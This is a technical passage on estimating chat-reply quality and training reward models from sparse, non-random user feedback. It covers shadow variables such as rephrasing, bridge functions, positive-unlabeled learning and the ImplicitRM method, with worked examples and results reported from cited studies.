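Bailey applied randomised instruments to a 2019 poll of American adults. His estimate of support for Donald Trump in the Midwest was 10 points higher than the conventionally weighted estimate. He cautions that the method can do worse than ordinary weighting if the instrument appeals more to one side. For example, a recruitment method that attracted only Joe Biden's supporters could lead researchers to conclude from the model that the poll had underestimated Biden's support.

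### When the style of a reply affects the prompt

Bailey's warning matters especially for reward models, which need a separate estimate for each kind of reply. In the earlier example, the plain and agreeable styles both satisfy 80% of users, but dissatisfied users rate 5% of plain replies and only 1% of agreeable ones. If prominent buttons raise every rating rate by five percentage points, then for both styles the share of replies with a thumbs up rises by 4 points and the share with a thumbs down rises by 1 point. Dividing the increase in thumbs up by the total increase gives an estimate of 80% for both styles, which removes the agreeable style's unearned advantage.

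But the warmth of an agreeable reply may discourage complaints under prominent buttons as well as plain ones. Suppose the new buttons raise the rating rate of dissatisfied users by only one point when the reply is agreeable. Thumbs down then increase by 0.2 points, and the estimate for the agreeable style is 4.0 / 4.2, or 95%. Its raw positive share with plain buttons was 80%, which happened to be correct. A reward model trained on the corrected figures would still score the agreeable style higher, and the company's experiment would appear to justify this.

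To depend less on such assumptions, a company has to get more people to answer. If half of users answered the prompt, the worst-case range would narrow to 50 points, and if 90% answered, it would narrow to 10. At that point the company is surveying a random sample directly rather than adjusting a button, and a later section covers such surveys.

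## Can what users do next stand in for a missing rating?

Users who leave no rating often do something else that the log records, such as rephrasing their question. Suppose dissatisfied users rephrase equally often whether or not they rate, and the same is true of satisfied users. A company can then work out how many of its silent users were satisfied from how often they rephrase. In the running example, this gives the correct 80%. The assumption could fail in chat products in several ways, often without leaving any sign in the log.

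### Shadow variables

Rephrasing serves here as a *shadow variable*. *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random* (Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng, 2015) defines this as a fully observed variable that meets two conditions. Among cases with the same recorded facts, it must be related to the missing value (relevance). Among cases that also share that value, it must be unrelated to whether the value is missing (exclusion). An instrument, by contrast, affects only whether people respond. The names are easy to confuse because some statisticians call a shadow variable a "nonresponse instrument", as *Nonparametric Estimation of Path-specific Effects in Presence of Nonignorable Missing Covariates* (2024) notes.

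Miao and colleagues use a study of children's mental health in Connecticut as an example. Some teachers did not return their assessments, possibly because of what they thought of the child, but every child had a separate report from a parent. The parent's opinion probably resembles the teacher's, but once we know what the teacher thought, the parent's opinion is unlikely to tell us anything more about whether the teacher returned the form.

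### An example with rephrasing

Suppose that 10% of satisfied users in the running example rephrase their request in the next message, and 60% of dissatisfied users do.

| | Replies | Rated | Raters who rephrase | All users who rephrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 8,000 | 80 | 8 (10%) | 800 |
| Dissatisfied | 2,000 | 100 | 60 (60%) | 1,200 |
| All | 10,000 | 180 | 68 (38%) | 2,000 (20%) |

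The company can see who rated, which raters rephrased, and the totals in the bottom row. Exclusion means that the 10% and 60% found among raters also apply to silent users, so the share *q* of satisfied users must solve

0.10*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*) = 0.20,

which gives 80%. With 8,000 satisfied and 2,000 dissatisfied users, the 80 thumbs up and 100 thumbs down then imply rating rates of 1% and 5%.

Without rephrasing, the log had two numbers for three unknowns. Rephrasing adds three numbers and two unknowns, the rates of 10% and 60%, so there are now five of each. Miao and colleagues credit Ma, Geng and Hu (2003) with proving that these equations always have a single solution when the outcome and the shadow variable each take two values and both conditions hold.

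Now suppose that, among dissatisfied users who don't rate, a third of those who would have rephrased give up instead. Dissatisfied non-raters then rephrase 40% of the time, while dissatisfied raters still rephrase 60% of the time. The overall rephrasing rate falls to 16.2%, and the same calculation gives a quality of 88%. Nothing in the log indicates an error, because a product with 88% satisfied users and a valid shadow variable could have produced the same data.

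The company can't test exclusion by checking whether rephrasing predicts leaving a rating. In the original example, where exclusion holds, 3.4% of users who rephrase leave a rating, compared with 1.4% of the rest, because dissatisfied users do more of both. In simulations, Bücker (2026, *The price of a weak shadow variable*) also found that even a valid shadow variable appeared related to who responded, and that the relationship appeared stronger when the variable better predicted the outcome.

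### The bridge function

The same estimate can come from giving each silent user a score for what they did next. Li, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021), in *Nonparametric inference about mean functionals of nonignorable nonresponse data*, derive a formula for these scores. Here, it gives −0.8 for a rephrase and 1.2 for no rephrase. The average score is then 1 for satisfied users and 0 for dissatisfied ones:

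satisfied: 0.10 × (−0.8) + 0.90 × 1.2 = 1

dissatisfied: 0.60 × (−0.8) + 0.40 × 1.2 = 0.

The average score over any large group equals the share of satisfied users in it, although neither score makes sense as one user's satisfaction. Across all 10,000 users, the average is 0.20 × (−0.8) + 0.80 × 1.2 = 0.8.

A rule that assigns such scores is called a *bridge function*. Writing *W* for the shadow variable and *b* for the bridge function, the general requirement is

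E[*b*(*X*, *W*) | *X*, *Y*] = *Y*.

Developers can learn *b* from rated replies alone, because exclusion means that users with the same *X* and *Y* behave alike afterwards whether or not they rate. They can apply *b* to the unrated replies without estimating anyone's feedback propensity.

The scores could also serve as labels for training a reward model, but not with the usual cross-entropy loss. With a label of 1.2, that loss falls without limit as the predicted probability approaches 1, so a large model could drive it down by memorising examples. Squared error avoids this problem and still leads to the right prediction on average.

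### When one variable is not enough

A shadow variable has to vary enough to separate the possible opinions. Suppose 10% of satisfied users, 50% of neutral users and 60% of dissatisfied users rephrase. If 20% of silent users rephrase, the silent group could be 80% satisfied and 20% dissatisfied, or 75% satisfied and 25% neutral. Miao and colleagues note that the data may not settle the answer when there are three possible outcomes and the shadow variable has only two values.

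*Completeness* is the condition that rules out such ambiguity. When there are only a few possible outcomes, we can check it with a table that has a column for each opinion and a row for each next action, where each entry is how often users with that opinion take that action. A bridge function exists if no column is a weighted combination of the others. With three opinions and only two rows, some column is always a weighted combination of the others, so developers would need to distinguish at least three kinds of next action.

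Li and colleagues show that the average can be determined without completeness. Suppose neutral users rephrase 35% of the time instead of 50%, and count as half satisfied. An overall rephrasing rate of 20% could then mean 80% satisfied and 20% dissatisfied, or 60% satisfied and 40% neutral. We can't tell from the log which is true, but average satisfaction is 80% in both cases because the rephrasing rate falls in a straight line as satisfaction rises.

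A partial check is possible when there are more kinds of next action than opinions. Li and colleagues prove that when several bridge functions fit, they must all give the same average. Suppose 30% of satisfied raters and 5% of dissatisfied ones write "thanks". If 25% of all users write it, the estimated quality is 80%, the same as the estimate from rephrasing. If only 15% do, the estimate is 40%, so exclusion must fail for at least one of the two behaviours. Agreement is less conclusive than disagreement, because the same flaw could affect both estimates.

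### Weak shadow variables

A shadow variable can satisfy both conditions and still be too weak to use. If satisfied users rephrased 18% of the time and dissatisfied users 28%, the overall rate would still be 20%, but the bridge scores would be −7.2 for users who rephrased and 2.8 for those who didn't. With 180 ratings, the standard error of the estimated quality would rise from about 6 percentage points to about 36. In about one log in twenty, satisfied raters would appear to rephrase more often than dissatisfied ones.

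A weak proxy, like a weak instrument, also magnifies violations of the assumptions. If an unrelated habit made silent users rephrase two percentage points less often, the estimate would rise by about 4 points with the original rates but by about 20 with the weaker ones.

Bücker used simulations to measure how a weak shadow variable affects error. The variable's correlation with the unexplained part of the outcome ranged from 0.05 to 0.5, and ignoring the missing data gave an error of about 0.5. With a correlation of 0.05 and 500 cases, a method like the bridge function had a typical error of 0.73, which is worse than no correction. Penalising extreme solutions lowered it to 0.46. With a correlation of 0.5 and 8,000 cases, the error was 0.025 with or without the penalty.

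Bücker recommends checking how much the shadow variable adds to predicting the outcome among people who responded. A chi-squared statistic of 10 per degree of freedom is the usual minimum. In the running example, the statistic is about 50 with the original rephrasing rates and 2.5 with the weaker ones.

Analysts often omit this check, in Bücker's experience. In 2013, Bücker and colleagues studied 9,780 loan applications to a German bank, which could observe repayment only for the 4,000 it accepted. They used months at the current address as a shadow variable because it seemed to have no effect on acceptance. Bücker's new analysis shows that it hardly predicted repayment either, with a statistic of 0.33. As a result, the 95% range for how much being a good risk multiplied the odds of acceptance ran from 1.6 to about 630,000. A developer who searches a log for a variable unrelated to who rates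 could make the same mistake and pick one that is also unrelated to satisfaction.

### Using the next state of a sequential process

Records of sequential decisions often already include the next step. Wei and colleagues study processes in which a decision-maker observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For example, a doctor might observe a patient's condition, choose a dose and then see how the patient changes. Whether a reward is missing from the records depends on its size. The researchers use the next state as the shadow variable.

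Their main assumption is *no future dependence*, which means that, given the current state, action and reward, whether the reward was recorded is unrelated to anything that happens later. This lets them learn the bridge function from the recorded rewards. Because few cases share exactly the same state and reward, they train two models against each other. One is trained to fit the bridge function, and the other to find combinations of state, action and reward where the function's average score differs from the reward. They then use the bridge function to fill in the missing rewards and estimate how well a new policy would do.

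In simulations where low rewards were more likely to be missing, this method had the lowest mean squared error at every sample size from 64 to 2,048 sequences. In one comparison, its error was around 0.01, while the best alternative's was above 0.1 even with only 20% of rewards missing. The advantage shrank when the reward followed a linear formula, and with 80% of those rewards missing, ordinary prediction of the missing values did about as well.

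Wei and colleagues also used hospital records of 13,943 patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The reward was how much a patient's organ failure score improved over each four-hour period. Because the records contained every reward, the team could hide some, mostly low ones, and compare each method's estimate with the estimate from the complete data.

| Rewards hidden | Complete data | Bridge function | Weighting | No correction |
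|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.94 | 2.99 | 4.15 | 4.54 |
| 40% | 2.81 | 3.39 | 5.58 | 5.81 |
| 60% | 2.46 | 3.81 | 7.10 | 7.33 |
| 80% | 2.32 | 4.98 | 11.91 | 11.76 |

The bridge function was far better than the alternatives, but with 80% of rewards hidden, its estimate was still more than double the correct value. The conditions were also unusually favourable. The team's rule for hiding rewards guaranteed that the exclusion condition held, and the state included the organ-failure score, so a hidden reward could be recovered exactly by subtracting the next score from the current one. Chat logs are usually missing more than 80% of ratings, and what users do next is a much noisier sign of satisfaction.

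### Using a shadow variable to find the weights

Wang and colleagues, whose work on people dropping out of a series of decisions came up earlier, use a shadow variable to estimate propensities instead. They choose the propensities so that the weighted cases match everyone on the shadow variable. In the running example, each thumbs up gets one weight and each thumbs down another. The weighted raters must add up to 10,000 users, of whom 2,000 rephrase:

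80*w*₁ + 100*w*₀ = 10,000

8*w*₁ + 60*w*₀ = 2,000.

The solution is *w*₁ = 100 and *w*₀ = 20, the correct weights. This method and the bridge function give the same answer in this simple case, but they can differ when they have to rely on models.

Wang and colleagues also studied sepsis patients, about 72% of whom had incomplete records, mostly because of early discharge. Their shadow variable was the patient's previous score on a scale of consciousness. They argue that this score helps predict current health but doesn't help predict discharge once current health is known. Weighting raised the estimated values of four treatment policies only slightly, and nobody knows the true values.

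They then took 4,490 complete records and simulated dropout. For the doctors' own policy, the complete data gave a value of 1.08. The data left after dropout gave 0.50 without weighting and 0.99 with it. For three policies learned by algorithms, the unweighted estimates were too low by about 0.7 and the weighted ones too high by less than 0.1. The weighted estimates had standard errors of 0.5 to 0.8, so some of this accuracy may be due to chance.

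Weighting did much worse in tests by Wei and colleagues, where it was little better than no correction. They had adapted the method from data where patients drop out permanently to data where rewards are missing intermittently, so their results don't show how well it works in its original setting.

### Why chat is harder

Neither team tested its method on conversations, where the no-future-dependence assumption is much less plausible. A patient has a next state whether or not the hospital records the reward, but a chat user can close the app and never send another message. Counting these users as not rephrasing can produce the 88% error described above, and leaving them out limits the estimate to users who continued. Treating departure as a separate next action also fails, because a user who closes the app at once has no chance to rate the response. Departure then directly affects whether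 the user rates, which violates exclusion.

Pressing thumbs down can also change what the user does next. Suppose the product offers a new reply after a thumbs down, and the rephrasing rate among dissatisfied raters falls from 60% to 30% because some no longer need to rephrase. Silent users behave as before, so the estimated quality drops from 80% to about 51%. A company could avoid this error by using only behaviour from before the rating, or by withholding the new reply from a random group of users.

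Some people are also more vocal than others. Suppose half of dissatisfied users are vocal, and they rate 9% of replies and rephrase after 80%. The other half rate 1% and rephrase after 40%. On average, dissatisfied users still rate 5% of replies and rephrase after 60%, but most of those who rate are vocal, so 76% of dissatisfied raters rephrase. The company would estimate a quality of 85%. If the log identifies returning users, the company could reduce this error by comparing people who have rephrased equally often before.

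Shadow variables are useful for reward models because they allow each kind of reply to have its own rephrasing rates. Suppose the agreeable style from the earlier example, which satisfies 80% of users, discourages rephrasing as well as complaints. If 10% of satisfied users and 30% of dissatisfied users rephrase after an agreeable reply, 14% of all its users do. Applying the plain style's rates of 10% and 60% would put the agreeable style's quality at 92%, while applying its own rates gives the correct 80%. The company would need a very large log to estimate the 30% rate, because the agreeable style gets only 20 thumbs down per 10,000 replies.

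Wang and colleagues advise a sensitivity analysis when a shadow variable's validity is in doubt. In the running example, the company could keep the rephrasing rate at 10% for satisfied users and vary it from 40% to 80% for dissatisfied silent users. With 20% of all users rephrasing, quality would then lie between 67% and 85%.

### A language model's score as a shadow variable

A language model can score every reply in the log, including those that nobody rated. Users never see the score, so it can't influence whether they rate. Whether the score meets the two conditions for a shadow variable still depends on which recorded facts the analysis holds fixed.

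If the analysis holds the full text of the conversation fixed, the score adds no information about satisfaction. The language model computes the score from that text, so two users with identical conversations get the same score even if only one was satisfied. Scoring the same text repeatedly may give slightly different results, but this variation is unrelated to either user's opinion. The score therefore fails the relevance condition, even if it predicts satisfaction well across different conversations.

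A relevant score can still give a biased estimate if the analysis holds only the topic fixed, because the wording of a reply may affect both the score and whether users rate the reply. Suppose a log holds 10,000 plain replies and 10,000 agreeable ones, with the same rating rates as before. A language model approves 90% of the replies that satisfied users. Among the replies that dissatisfied users, it approves 40% of the plain ones but 80% of the agreeable ones, because their warmth misleads it. Overall, it approves 84% of replies. Because most ratings from dissatisfied users are on plain replies, it approves only 47% of the replies with a thumbs down, compared with 60% of all unsatisfactory replies. The estimated quality is then 86%, which is too high but much closer to the true 80% than the raw 57% is.

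Analysing the two styles separately removes this bias but weakens the shadow variable. Within the agreeable style, the language model approves 90% of satisfactory replies and 80% of unsatisfactory ones. The estimate for that style is correct on average, but with 100 ratings its standard error is about 32 points. In general, holding more of the text fixed makes the exclusion assumption more plausible, but the score then adds less information about satisfaction.

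A language model could instead score the messages that users send afterwards, which contain information that the reply does not. Wei and colleagues similarly suggest that, in their setting, a short summary of several future steps could reveal more about a missing reward than the next state alone. Such a score would have the same weaknesses as rephrasing, since vocal users write more complaints and users who leave write nothing.

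The score also can't serve as a shadow variable if the product uses it to decide when to ask for a rating, for example by asking mainly when a model predicts dissatisfaction. Bücker proves a version of this for lenders. If a lender selects applicants by predicting repayment from their characteristics as well as possible, any characteristic that improves the prediction also affects who is selected, so it can't satisfy exclusion.

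## What happens if silence is counted as approval?

Counting silence as approval makes a product look almost perfect when few dissatisfied users complain. Suppose users in the running example can only complain, and 5% of dissatisfied users do. Of 10,000 replies, 2,000 are unsatisfactory and 100 draw a complaint. A company that counts the other 9,900 as successes reports 99% satisfaction, but the true figure is 80%. If users can only press thumbs up, and 1% of satisfied users do, counting silence as disapproval gives 0.8%. These figures are the two worst-case bounds from the section on bounds and prior knowledge, because they rest on the most extreme assumptions about silent users that the log allows.

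*Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning* avoids both guesses. It treats complaints as known examples of dissatisfaction and silence as unlabeled, since a silent user may or may not have been satisfied. "Positive" means the class that has labels, here the dissatisfied users. If the log records only copies, hearts or thumbs up, satisfied users become the labeled class and the same mathematics applies with the roles reversed.

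In *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2018) say the simplest and most naive assumption is that every unlabeled example is negative. They say it remains popular because developers can then use standard classifiers. Meta AI made this assumption for its heart-based reward model when it labeled every message without a heart as 0.

### A constant factor

The basic result comes from Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. They wanted to find proteins that belonged in a specialised database but were missing from it. The database gave them thousands of positive examples but no negative ones.

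In the complaints example, only dissatisfied users complain, so for a reply with recorded facts *X*,

P(complaint | *X*) = P(dissatisfied | *X*) × P(complaint | dissatisfied, *X*).

Elkan and Noto assume that the labeled examples are a random draw from their class. Here, that means every dissatisfied user is equally likely to complain, whatever the reply was like. The last factor is then a constant, *c*, and

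P(dissatisfied | *X*) = P(complaint | *X*) / *c*.

Developers can estimate P(complaint | *X*) with an ordinary classifier that separates complaints from silence. In the running example, this probability is 1% for every reply. Dividing it by 5%, the share of dissatisfied users who complain, gives 20%, the true share of bad replies.

Developers who only want to rank replies don't need to know *c*. If three replies would dissatisfy 5%, 20% and 50% of users, their complaint rates are 0.25%, 1% and 2.5%. Counting silence as approval shrinks the gaps between the replies by a factor of 20 but keeps their order and the relative sizes of the gaps.

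The constant also gives the chance that a particular silent user was dissatisfied. If *g* is the reply's complaint probability, that chance is

[(1 − *c*) / *c*] × [*g* / (1 − *g*)],

or 19 × 0.01/0.99 = 19% in the example. Elkan and Noto put each unlabeled example into the training data twice, here once as dissatisfied with a weight of 19% and once as satisfied with a weight of 81%. Adding the 100 complaints to 19% of the 9,900 silent users gives 2,000 dissatisfied users again.

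### Finding the constant

The log does not record *c*. Elkan and Noto estimate it by averaging the classifier's predictions over labeled examples held out of training. In a simulation where they labeled a fifth of the positive examples, 20 held-out examples gave an estimate of 0.193, close to the true 0.2.

This works when the recorded facts determine an example's class. If everyone who gets a certain reply is dissatisfied, the probability of a complaint about that reply equals *c*. The table shows what happens in the running example when the text is less conclusive. The lower two rows use the same pairs of groups as the earlier section on whether text makes ratings missing at random.

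| Satisfied users in each group of replies | Complaint rate in each group | Estimated *c* | Estimated share dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (one group) | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| 90% and 40% | 0.5% and 3% | 2% | 50% |
| 99% and 1% | 0.05% and 4.95% | 4.8% | 21% |

In the top row, the classifier predicts a 1% chance of a complaint for every reply, so the method estimates that each dissatisfied user has a 1% chance of complaining and that every user is dissatisfied. In the middle row, dividing the worse group's 3% complaint rate by 2% gives the impossible result that 150% of its users were dissatisfied. Elkan and Noto also consider using the highest prediction as *c*, which would give 33% here, but they prefer the average because a single prediction is noisier.

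Bekker and Davis describe weaker assumptions that can also determine *c*. One is that some recognisable kind of example always belongs to the labeled class. For instance, presumably no user is satisfied with an empty reply. If 5% of users who receive one complain, *c* is 5%, provided that users are as likely to complain about empty replies as about vague ones.

Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) point out in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that the usual assumptions all attribute as many missing labels as possible to a low labeling rate. For complaints, this means choosing the highest share of dissatisfied users that a constant *c* allows. A company that distrusts the 99% figure could therefore get an estimate that is far too pessimistic.

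### Training without satisfied examples

Developers can also build the correction into the training loss. Let *q* be the share of satisfied users, as before. With complete data, the average loss would be

(1 − *q*)*D*⁻ + *qS*⁺,

where *D*⁻ is the average loss on dissatisfied users' replies when their label is "bad", and *S*⁺ is the average loss on satisfied users' replies when their label is "good". Complaints supply examples for *D*⁻, but the log has no known examples for *S*⁺.

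The way round this is to label every reply in the log "good". The average loss is then

*A*⁺ = (1 − *q*)*D*⁺ + *qS*⁺,

where *D*⁺ is the loss on dissatisfied users' replies when they wrongly carry the label "good". Solving for *qS*⁺ and substituting gives

loss = (1 − *q*)*D*⁻ + *A*⁺ − (1 − *q*)*D*⁺.

Developers can estimate every average in this formula from complaints and the full log. In the running example, they would start with all 10,000 replies labeled "good". Each complaint stands for 20 dissatisfied users, so for each one they would add 20 copies of the reply labeled "bad" and subtract 20 copies labeled "good". That leaves 8,000 good replies and 2,000 bad ones.

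*Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, 2014) derives a simpler form for classification errors. It needs only *D*⁻ and *A*⁺, but it is correct only for losses where the penalties for the labels "good" and "bad" always add up to the same number. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, with 90% of examples in the positive class, a suitable loss gave error rates between 1.4% and 8.9%. A popular loss without this property gave about 9.9% on every pair, which is what a classifier gets by putting everything in the positive class. Cross-entropy also lacks the property, so a reward model needs the longer formula.

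### Why the loss can fall below zero

The subtraction makes the estimated loss unreliable for large models, which can memorise the complaints. Suppose a reward model gives each of the 100 replies that drew complaints a 99.99% chance of being bad, and every other reply a 1% chance. The subtracted term becomes so large that the estimated loss is −1.74, although a real cross-entropy loss can't be negative. On the full set of users, this model's loss would be 0.88, worse than the 0.50 from predicting a 20% chance of dissatisfaction for everyone.

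Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, fix this by using the fact that *qS*⁺ is a loss on real satisfied users and so can't be less than zero. Their version is

loss = (1 − *q*)*D*⁻ + max{0, *A*⁺ − (1 − *q*)*D*⁺}.

In the example, this replaces the −1.74 with zero, so making the subtracted term larger brings no further benefit. During training, if the second term falls below a chosen limit on a small batch of examples, Kiryo and colleagues also adjust the model in the opposite direction to undo some of the memorisation.

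They tested this by training a neural network to separate even digits from odd ones, with 100 labeled examples and 59,900 unlabeled ones. With the original formula, the training loss kept falling while the loss on new digits rose. The non-negative version ended with the lowest loss on new digits, lower than that of a network trained on 100 positive and 50 negative labels. Cutting the loss off at zero makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but this bias shrinks rapidly as the amount of data grows.

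### The share of dissatisfied users

Both formulas require 1 − *q*, the share of dissatisfied users, which PU researchers call the *class prior*. Kiryo and colleagues assume it is known, but a company measuring quality can't assume this, because the class prior is what it is trying to measure. Knowing *c* would work equally well, because the overall complaint rate is *c* times the class prior.

The harm from a wrong class prior depends on the goal. Du Plessis and colleagues show that when the goal is to minimise the error rate, training fails if the estimated prior is at most half the true one. If 20% of users are dissatisfied and the company assumes 10%, training does not reward the classifier for identifying any of them. Assuming 15% makes the classifier behave as if the share were 11%, and assuming 30% makes it behave as if the share were 33%. Errors in the prior matter less when the labeled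 class is large. If thumbs up are the labels and 80% of users are satisfied, assumed shares of 70% and 90% have the effect of 75% and 83%.

For a flexible reward model trained with cross-entropy, a wrong prior multiplies every predicted chance of dissatisfaction by the same factor, as long as no prediction exceeds 100%. The model therefore still ranks replies correctly, but only if every dissatisfied user is equally likely to complain.

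### When some replies draw fewer complaints

Equal complaint rates are a stronger requirement than the constant κ that thumbs ratings need, because differences in how often users give feedback on different kinds of reply don't cancel when only complaints are counted. In the earlier example, dissatisfied users rated 10% of coding answers and 1% of poems. At equal quality, coding answers would draw ten times as many complaints per reply as poems, and a model that counts silence as approval would predict ten times as much dissatisfaction with them.

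Differences in tone affect the choice between replies to the same message. The plain and agreeable styles from earlier both dissatisfy 20% of users, but 5% of dissatisfied users complain about plain replies and only 1% about agreeable ones, so the overall complaint rates are 1.0% and 0.2%. Dividing both rates by 5% makes the agreeable style appear to dissatisfy only 4% of users.

The ranking of replies can still be correct when dissatisfied users complain about some replies more often than others. Bekker and Davis describe a *probabilistic gap* assumption, under which the chance of a label rises with the probability that the example belongs to the labeled class, and depends on nothing else. Suppose dissatisfied users complain 10% of the time about replies that disappoint half of users, and 5% of the time about replies that disappoint a fifth. The overall complaint rates are then 5% and 1%,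 which exaggerates the ratio between the two kinds of reply but keeps their order. An agreeable tone breaks this assumption because it suppresses complaints without making users happier.

If developers know each reply's complaint rate *e*(*X*) among dissatisfied users, they can still correct the loss. Bekker and colleagues give each labeled example a weight of 1/*e* in its own class and 1 − 1/*e* in the other. A complaint about a plain reply counts as 20 bad replies and −19 good ones, and a complaint about an agreeable reply as 100 and −99. The estimated dissatisfaction is then 20% for both styles. Bekker and colleagues prove that this loss is unbiased when the rates are right. Underestimating a rate is especially harmful. Assuming 0.5% for the agreeable style instead of 1% would double its estimated dissatisfaction to 40%. *PUe* (2026), which combines similar weights with neural networks,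 also warns of large bias when a wrong rate is close to zero.

Recommender systems use the same idea for clicks. In *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019) weight each click by the inverse of the chance that the user saw the item, much like the earlier correction for position in search results. They show that a common older method, which gives all clicks the same extra weight, has a biased loss when users are more likely to see some items than others. In their experiments, their own method helped most with rarely seen items. A chat company has much less control over which disappointed users complain than a recommender system has over which items its users see.

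### Estimating the labeling rate from the log

Developers can estimate only the product of the labeling rate and the class probability from the log, so they need a further assumption to separate the two. Bekker and colleagues assume that the labeling rate depends on fewer recorded facts than the class does. For example, if complaint rates depend only on the user's device, developers can treat each device separately and assume a constant *c* within it, but they still need one of the earlier assumptions to find each *c*. In chat, the wording of a reply probably affects both satisfaction and complaints, so it is hard to decide which facts to leave out of the labeling rate.

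In *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) instead assume that both probabilities follow logistic curves with different coefficients. They prove that the data then determine the two curves, but not which probability each curve describes. To settle this, they assume that the coefficients for the class probability have the larger sum of absolute values.

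That assumption is risky for copies. Whether a user copies a reply may depend heavily on its format, such as whether it contains code or a table, while satisfaction may depend only weakly on anything in the log. The rule would then pick the wrong curve, and a reward model trained this way would score replies higher for being easy to copy.

### ImplicitRM's four groups

ImplicitRM, Wang and colleagues' method for training reward models on copies, uses one neural network to estimate the chance that a user likes a reply and another to estimate the chance that the user is inclined to act on it. These two conditions sort users into four groups, and only the group that meets both produces copies.

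Suppose the networks estimate an 80% chance that a user likes a reply and a 10% chance that the user is inclined to copy. The table shows how the group probabilities change once the log records no copy.

| Group | Before | After no copy |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it, inclined to copy | 8% | 0% |
| Liked it, not inclined | 72% | 78% |
| Disliked it, inclined to copy | 2% | 2% |
| Disliked it, not inclined | 18% | 20% |

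In each round of training, ImplicitRM calculates these group probabilities from the networks' current estimates, then holds them fixed and uses them as labels. The uncopied reply above counts as 78% liked and 22% disliked when updating the first network, and as 2% inclined and 98% not inclined when updating the second. A copied reply counts as fully liked and fully inclined. The next round repeats the calculation with the updated networks.

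Bekker and colleagues published a very similar loop in 2018, but in theirs the labeling rate depends on fewer facts than the class does. They advised developers whose classes overlap to use the loop only to find the labeling rates, then retrain the classifier with the weighted loss described above. They also warned that a loss built from such group probabilities is a biased estimate of the true loss. A model can reduce it to zero by predicting that every example is positive, or, for copies, that users like every reply.

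### Is it unbiased?

Wang and colleagues call ImplicitRM "theoretically unbiased", but their proof assumes the group probabilities are correct. Those probabilities come from the two networks, so they are correct only if the networks have already learned what users like.

Training does not correct wrong initial estimates if they predict the observed copy rate. Suppose users copy 8% of some kind of reply, and the true figures are 80% liked and 10% inclined, as above. If the networks start with these figures, their estimates imply that an uncopied reply has a 78% chance of having been liked. The first network's next label then averages 8% from copied replies plus 78% of the remaining 92%, which is 80% again. If the networks start with the figures reversed, at 10% liked and 80% inclined, that chance is only 2%. The next label then averages 8% plus 2% of 92%, or 10%, so the wrong estimate also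 stays the same. This happens with any two figures whose product is 8%, including 100% liked and 8% inclined.

The result of training therefore depends on the starting point and on which patterns the networks can learn easily. If both networks start at 50% for every reply and can fit any pattern, this procedure treats them identically, and both end at the square root of the copy rate, about 28% here. Since the square root rises with the copy rate, the resulting reward model would rank replies exactly as a model that counts silence as disapproval does. In ImplicitRM, the two networks have the same shape and receive the same input, so nothing in the design itself leads one to learn satisfaction and the other to learn the inclination to copy.

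### Results on simulated feedback

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets in which people or language models had already judged each reply. HelpSteer rates how helpful replies are, PKU-SafeRLHF grades how harmful they are, and UltraFeedback has the GPT-4 scores mentioned earlier. The team split the replies in each dataset into good and bad at the median score, then simulated users copying some of the good ones. They measured success by R², the share of variation in the true labels that a model's predictions explain.

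| Dataset | Silence as disapproval | Inverse propensity weighting | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.055 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.148 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.591 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets. Another method, SelectMix, had a lower average absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, so the ranking of the best methods depends partly on the measure.

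The simulation left out the problem that ImplicitRM is meant to solve, which is that users are more likely to copy some good replies than others. Wang and colleagues chose at random, at a set rate, which good replies to mark as copied, so every good reply in a dataset had the same chance, as Elkan and Noto assume. Under that assumption, counting silence as disapproval ranks replies correctly and only makes the predictions too low. R² penalises low predictions heavily. Suppose half of all replies are good, the text shows which ones, and users copy half of the good ones. A model that predicts each reply's chance of being copied would rank every reply correctly but have an R² of only 0.5. Dividing its predictions by *c*, the share of good replies that are copied, would raise that to 1. Wang and colleagues don't report this correction or any measure of ranking.

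This also explains much of the effect the team saw when they varied the copy rate. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's R² was higher than that of counting silence as disapproval by about 0.65 when users copied 10% of good replies, and by 0.10 when they copied 90%. Rarer feedback lowers the uncorrected predictions, so there is more to correct. Even 10% is high compared with real products. On Meta AI, users heart about one message in a thousand.

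In another test, the team froze the network that estimates the inclination to copy. R² fell by 30% on HelpSteer and 18% on PKU-SafeRLHF. They interpret this as evidence that the inclination differs between replies, but in their simulation it was the same for all good replies. R² may have fallen just because the frozen network's estimates were too high or too low overall.

The comparison with Kiryo and colleagues' non-negative loss is more informative, because that method is designed for random labeling and also corrects the level of the predictions. ImplicitRM's R² was higher by 0.03 on HelpSteer, 0.05 on UltraFeedback and 0.14 on PKU-SafeRLHF. So ImplicitRM can learn well from scarce positive labels when the labeling is random, even though it isn't guaranteed to separate liking from copying correctly.

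In the main tests, the networks were small additions to a frozen language model that other developers had already trained as a reward model. Its internal representation of a reply probably separated good replies from bad ones before ImplicitRM was trained on any copies. All the methods in the table shared this advantage. The good results on PKU-SafeRLHF don't depend on starting from a reward model, however. When the team tried five ordinary language models on that dataset, ImplicitRM still raised R² substantially, for example from 0.479 to 0.755 with Qwen3-8B.

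### Effects on a trained assistant

Finally, Wang and colleagues used reward models trained on the PKU-SafeRLHF data to train two small assistants. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged whether their replies to harmful requests were safe. The table shows the share of safe replies for Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B.

| Reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence as disapproval | 84% | 90% | 77% |
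| SelectMix | 90% | 94% | 84% |
| ImplicitRM | 93% | 97% | 88% |

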